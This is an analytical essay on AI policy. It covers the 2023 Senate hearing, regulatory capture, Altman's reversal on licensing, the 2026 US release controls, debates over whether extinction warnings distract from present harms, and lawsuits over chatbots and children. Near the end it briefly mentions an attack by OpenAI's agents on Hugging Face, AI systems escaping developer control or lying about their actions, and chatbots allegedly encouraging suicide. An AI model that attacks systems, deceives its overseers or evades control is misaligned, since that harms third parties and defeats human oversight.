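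Montgomery made much the same argument on behalf of IBM. She told Graham that she did not think AI needed its own agency, and told Chris Coons of Delaware that she did not want to slow down regulation of real risks when existing authorities could act. But when Booker questioned her, she agreed that she could imagine the need for a specialized agency. The two companies at the hearing disagreed about its main proposal, and IBM's position was closer than OpenAI's to that of the ethics researchers. This weakens the claim that the industry had a common plan, although both companies may have been following their own interests.

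To get around captured agencies, Hawley proposed a federal right of action that would let anyone harmed by generative AI, for example by false medical or election information, sue the company alone or in a class action. Altman seemed to think people could already sue, but he said clearer laws would be good. Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade or more, and that nobody knows which laws apply when a foreign actor produces billions of pieces of misinformation. Hawley replied that the mere threat of a lawsuit was powerful, and wondered how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion. Montgomery agreed with Blumenthal that her idea of a duty of care fitted Hawley's plan.

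Hawley's plan to let people sue AI companies was a real answer to regulatory capture, because a company can win over a regulator more easily than it can win over every future plaintiff and jury. The plan works best when an identifiable person has been harmed and is alive to sue. It would do less about the future systems for which Altman proposed licensing.

The fear of capture can also benefit industry. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a LessWrong post, describes companies that oppose regulation by warning of "regulatory capture." Hawley was not doing this, since his alternative would have exposed the companies to more risk. But an argument against every possible regulator would leave the companies' situation unchanged.

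### Altman's reversal

Congress did not create the agency. In his article on the hearing's second anniversary, Marcus wrote that OpenAI had been lobbying the European Union to water down its AI Act while Altman was telling Congress that he supported regulation. According to Marcus, Altman at one point threatened to take OpenAI out of the EU. Because the lobbying and the testimony overlapped, a change of mind cannot explain why Altman was for regulation in Washington and against it in Brussels. He might sincerely have wanted licenses for future models and still have thought the European rules were bad. But a company doing what Broussard and Blumenthal described would also behave this way.

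In May 2025, Altman testified to Congress for the first time since the 2023 hearing. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that ill-considered rules should not slow down American AI, and Fortune (2025) again found the lawmakers largely friendly and deferential. He also opposed making companies get government approval before releasing a model, which is essentially what a license would require. PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders Urge Congress for ‘Light-Touch’ AI Regulations* reports that executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave also wanted light regulation. Marcus concluded that he had probably been wrong to believe Altman in 2023.

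Between 2023 and 2025, Altman went from asking for licensing to opposing its main purpose, government approval before release, though he could reply that he had always worried about regulation going too far. The first peril he mentioned to Welch in 2023 was that an agency might slow down American industry while China or somebody else made faster progress. By 2025, competition with China was the subject of the whole hearing.

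Talking about existential risk may have helped Altman win the senators' trust in 2023, but when he resisted regulation in 2025, he relied on fear of China instead. That argument is more useful to a company that wants to avoid rules, because a warning that AI could kill everyone is a reason for more regulation.

Other executives' public statements, like Altman's, differed from what the industry was doing. David Evan Harris, a former member of Meta's responsible AI team, told the same Senate subcommittee in 2024 that chief executives called for regulation and then lobbyists came in to kill or hobble it, according to *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety*.

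Research on AI policy has raised similar concerns about capture. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, who were mostly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favored some goals over others. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news coverage of major AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture (University of Edinburgh, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*). *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, their paper, warns of the companies' growing influence over the rule of law. News stories can show that companies use a method of influence, but they are weaker evidence of how much it changed any law.

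### The release controls of 2026

In 2026 the US government began to control the release of powerful models, which sounds like what Altman had asked for in 2023. At first, this looked like a success for people who wanted light rules. On June 2, President Donald Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary system of testing before release. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), the investor David Sacks secured the voluntary terms and a testing period of only 30 days, although some people had pushed to make the system mandatory. The order also contained a sentence denying that it authorized any mandatory licensing.

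Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreigners, to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had to withdraw them from the public until July 1. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" in a post, and the administration allowed a broad launch in July. In August, the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but refused to publish it.

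Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the system is voluntary in name only. He writes that after what had happened to Anthropic, every other company had to treat a request as a threat. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, he again described the result as licensing in practice.

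Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the government had acted against Anthropic without any formal testing or agreed threshold, apparently after Amazon reported a way around a model's safeguards. The article called this "the worst version" of licensing. Altman had instead proposed a license with safety standards, specific tests and independent auditors. By the time of the action against Anthropic, some people in the industry were longing for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

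The controls are poor evidence that licensing protects the leading companies, since the government used them first against one of those companies. But they do show what the hypothetical challenger has to fear. Conner imagines a president who holds back one company's model and approves a competitor's because his family has invested in the competitor. That would be government favoritism rather than capture by the industry as a whole.

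The evidence best supports one of the three forms of capture, in which companies welcome regulation in general but resist particular rules. OpenAI's lobbying in Europe, Altman's reversal and Harris's testimony all fit this pattern. Senators did depend on executives for expertise in 2023, but that dependence did not lead to the agency Altman had recommended. There is little sign that his proposed license kept anyone out of the market, because Congress never enacted it.

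### Campaigners against companies

If companies used warnings of extinction to get the rules they wanted, one would expect them to be on good terms with the people who organize the warnings. This was plausible in May 2023, because Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. But in November 2026 the center published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The center also objected that in February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

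Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed the statement, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). In *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signers were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so not all of them necessarily feared extinction. But an organization working on behalf of the AI companies would probably not have attacked one of the largest just before it sold shares to the public. The statement could still benefit Anthropic's competitors, much as critics of the pause letter suspected that the letter would benefit Musk.

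## The charge that future risks push aside present harms

The distraction argument does not depend on the charges of hype and capture. Someone can sincerely warn of extinction and be hostile to the AI companies, yet still draw attention away from people AI is already harming.

The charge has three premises: the attention of voters, newspapers, legislators and foundations is scarce; warnings about existential risk use up attention that present harms need; and people would do more about present harms without those warnings. Critics usually take the last premise for granted, but a senator who stopped worrying about extinction might turn to China or copyright instead of biased hiring software.

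Myers West said the pause letter's focus on hypothetical risks distracted "from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now," according to the AI Now Institute. Oremus applied the same argument to the Senate hearing, telling On the Media that the more people focus on how smart AI could be someday, the less they focus on how it falls short today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that in June 2023 Gebru described the story of an existential threat as a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. The paper also lists Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, among those who wanted full attention for current problems, which suggests that technology companies can find the distraction argument useful too.

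### Who got to testify

Seats at a hearing are scarce, and the Senate hearing had three. Oremus pointed out that none went to the researchers who first warned the public about large language models, in the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google. Noble told CNBC that most of the women she knew who had led the study of AI's harms for 20 years received neither White House invitations nor money from the National Science Foundation. Mitchell wanted Congress to hear from people who audit AI tools, and Myers West suggested experts on labor and climate.

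These requests were reasonable, but advocates of existential risk had not taken the seats. Noble herself blamed executives, saying that a photograph of Altman and the heads of Google and Microsoft at the White House that month showed "who has put themselves in charge."

Many of the critics preferred enforcing existing law, which also competes less with talk of extinction than a new law would. The Federal Trade Commission had already warned AI companies in early 2023 against making false claims about their products. Enforcement needs staff and money, but it can proceed while senators debate superintelligence.

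Ethics researchers soon got more chances to testify to Congress. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who had built a responsible-AI practice at the consulting firm Accenture, testified to the House science committee on June 22, 2023. In *Submitted Written Testimony*, Chowdhury (2023) recalled that "AI disaster hype" was already around seven years earlier. On October 18, Bender testified to two of the committee's subcommittees. The House Science Committee (2023) lists three other witnesses: an official from the government's standards institute, a managing director of the company Scale AI, and a co-head of the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

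In *Written Testimony*, Bender (2023) suggested that the members talk about automation instead of "artificial intelligence" and ask who benefits from it, who is harmed, who is accountable and which existing rules apply. She called discussions of malevolent thinking machines "a deflection and a distraction," because they hide people's choices and direct attention to imaginary scenarios.

Her list of real harms included synthetic text polluting the information supply, discrimination in housing and employment, exploitation of workers, surveillance, and the use of automated systems to cut social benefits. She asked for disclosure of automation and training data, a person or company accountable for every output, and recourse for people harmed by automated systems. She also wanted national funding for humanities and social science research on technology. She makes a good case that these harms deserve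 attention, but she does not try to show that Congress was neglecting them because of existential risk.

That autumn, Schumer and three other senators held the AI Insight Forums, nine closed meetings with outside experts. Deborah Raji, an expert on auditing algorithms, and Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO labor federation, attended the first, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum*. Julia Stoyanovich, a responsible-AI researcher at New York University, took part in the fourth, according to NYU Tandon's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ tracker*. By December, Myers West had testified about concentration in the AI industry.

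More than 150 experts participated in all, according to the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*. When Bender and Hanna reviewed a list of them on their podcast, Bender noticed that 55 came from the technology industry, not counting venture capitalists. So researchers of present harms did take part, but the industry had a much larger presence.

### What lawmakers, reporters and funders attended to

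One of the nine forums was about "doomsday scenarios," according to Fortune (2023). Others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. The contributors to the doomsday forum were also more mixed than its title suggests. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, lists Janet Haven, who runs Data & Society, an institute that studies technology's social effects, and the data scientist Renée Cummings. It also lists Bengio and Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years.

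Schumer gave each of the 17 participants 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)," the probability they gave to a catastrophe from AGI, and their "p(hope)." Bender compared this to a conversation in a college dormitory and said lawmakers should be thinking about labor rights, privacy and how companies test their products. The exercise was a poor use of the experts' time because nobody can defend such a number in 30 seconds, but it took up a small part of one forum.

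Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press and the guest on that podcast, pointed to innovation as another priority competing for the senators' attention. He recalled that Schumer had introduced the forums by calling innovation their North Star, and concluded that the senators were never going to get in the way of innovation. A senator who puts innovation first has a reason to delay rules on biased software even if no one mentions extinction.

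California offers a better test, because its governor, Gavin Newsom, considered bills of both kinds in 2024. He signed several on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues cite these decisions, along with President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They concede that the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 emphasized existential risk, but argue that international meetings naturally take up global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming more than habitat loss. That is a fair explanation of the agenda, but present harms still got less time at the most prominent AI meeting of the year.

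The critics' best example of a distracted politician is Bernie Sanders. In a May 2026 episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 about his panel, Hanna complained that he mentioned data centers and labor but concentrated on doom. Maréchal contrasted this with what she called his "long and correct focus on labor." If they are right, the warnings drew one influential senator's attention away from present harms, as the argument predicts. However, they were judging from a single event, and a count of his speeches and bills would be better evidence.

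Future risks can push aside present harms more easily in press coverage than in a hearing, because a headline usually mentions only one danger. Readers of the stories that led with Altman's remark about significant harm to the world learned less about housing discrimination or false election information than people who watched the hearing.

The Ford Foundation has increased its funding for two AI ethics groups. It gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after the spring's warnings about extinction. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which studies bias in AI, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. Swoboda and colleagues also cite Google search data in which interest in AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew.

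None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings, since ChatGPT increased interest in almost everything to do with AI. But the evidence does count against the simplest version of the argument, that attention to one kind of risk visibly reduces attention to the other. Noble's complaint about research money concerned which departments received it, not extinction. She told CNBC that humanists and social scientists had uncovered many of the harms, and that the resulting funding then went to computer science departments that work with industry.

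### What the experiments found

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, conducted between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

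One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential threats from AI. Other groups read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

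The table gives the effects of reading the existential-risk stories. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the stories had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they tested many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
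| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
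| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The stories made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Only one result suggested that they also distracted people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

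This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not crowd out people's other worries about AI. It is much weaker evidence about Congress, because participants could give every risk the highest rating, while a committee has limited time for hearings and must choose which risks to discuss. The experiments also measured reactions to five short items, whereas senators and editors had been hearing about extinction for months. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

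### Whether anyone has to choose

Swoboda and colleagues give a more detailed version of the distraction argument than its advocates do. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies steer debate toward the future, and leads politicians to propose laws about AI that does not exist yet. If it has these effects, it distracts from real harms.

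They doubt every step of this argument. They attribute the rise in investment more to ChatGPT than to fear of extinction, and they note that tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions, usually by playing risks down. Google's chief executive publicly called biased output from the company's image generator "unacceptable," which would not keep attention on the distant future. Even if all four effects were real, both present and future risks could receive more investment or attention.

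Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he is not a neutral judge. Still, the analysis shows a real weakness in the critics' case, since they often treat two things that happened together as cause and effect. It is less successful at showing that there was no distraction at all, because another explanation for a company's influence does not rule out that fear of extinction added to it.

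The authors also accept that a law could distract from present harms if it placed burdens on companies only once AI reached some future capability. They say political leaders have not taken this approach. Altman's proposed license for progress toward AGI came close. It would have distracted from present harms if Congress had adopted it and considered AI regulation complete.

Another reply starts from how much is at stake. In June 2023, Nature published an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The philosopher Huw Price thought this ignored a basic rule of safety, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before one can ignore it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers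 had aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but its engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. Price suggests holding a technology that might kill everyone to a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights.

Price's rule is a good reason not to dismiss existential risk, but it can also justify neglecting present harms, as the critics fear. A 1-in-10,000 chance of killing eight billion people means an average of 800,000 deaths. Someone who allocated money by that figure alone might spend almost nothing on preventing wrongful arrests or biased loans. Price does not recommend this. He wants one community to work on both kinds of risk, partly because good AI governance has to address both and partly because decisions made now can limit later choices. He acknowledges that time and money are limited, and thinks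 cooperation would waste less of them.

How much addressing present harms competes with preventing future risks depends on the measure taken. In *Written Testimony*, Margaret Mitchell (2024) told the Senate subcommittee that although people disagree about whether to prioritize current harms or existential risk, "the solutions are largely the same." Her main example was training data. Developers who know that a dataset contains pictures of children can expect the model to be able to generate more. Similarly, she argued, a model is most likely to activate weapons and lie about it if its training data contains something similar. She wanted companies to document their data and run controlled tests as models grow, with independent parties seeing the most sensitive material in confidence.

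Disclosure of training data is a sensible shared demand, and Marcus and Bender had both made it. Mitchell probably overstated how much it would do about loss of control. For example, a catalog of training data might not have predicted the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Independent audits of how models behave are more useful for addressing both present harms and loss of control, since the same auditors can look for racial bias and for attempts to get around restrictions.

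Other measures help with only one problem. A right to appeal an automated decision about benefits would not stop a system that had escaped its developer's control, and a limit on computing power would not help a tenant whom a screening program had wrongly rejected. Legislators have to divide their time between the two kinds. But *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), the paper Dori-Hacohen co-wrote, argues that the harms of existing AI can magnify other existential risks. If so, some of the work that critics want done today would also make a catastrophe less likely.

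### Chatbots and children

Marcus cited a chatbot linked to a suicide, and Ossoff raised concerns about children. These issues later became a major legal problem for OpenAI. The subcommittee returned to children's safety at a hearing that September, which also covered jobs, national security and copyright, according to a summary by Tiber Creek Group, a government-relations firm.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. Adam's father testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee the next month. In October, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to bar companies from offering AI companions to minors, 29 months after they heard Marcus's warning.

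Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on October 14, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections."

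Existential-risk talk probably does not explain the delay in Congress. Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill mainly about social media, in February 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The bill stalled even though the danger of social media to teenagers was widely accepted as real. Congress did not spend the lost time legislating on existential risk either, since it did not create the licensing agency Altman had proposed.

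Congress can act on a present harm when the problem is narrow and few people will defend it. In May 2025, the Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including images made with AI. Broader rules face much stronger opposition. *AI #123*, by thezvi, reports that Congress came close that summer to restricting the states' power to regulate AI, until Blackburn abandoned a compromise and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from a budget bill. The measure's supporters worried about overregulation rather than extinction, and it could have blocked many state laws on present harms.

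In 2023, when AI was new to most senators and they were unusually willing to listen, discussion of p(doom) may still have taken up time they could have used to ask OpenAI how it would handle a suicidal teenager. But extinction has since become a much more popular subject, and officials have still acted on present harms. In September 2026, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives," passed 100 million views, according to Fortune (2026). The eight attorneys general sued OpenAI a month later.
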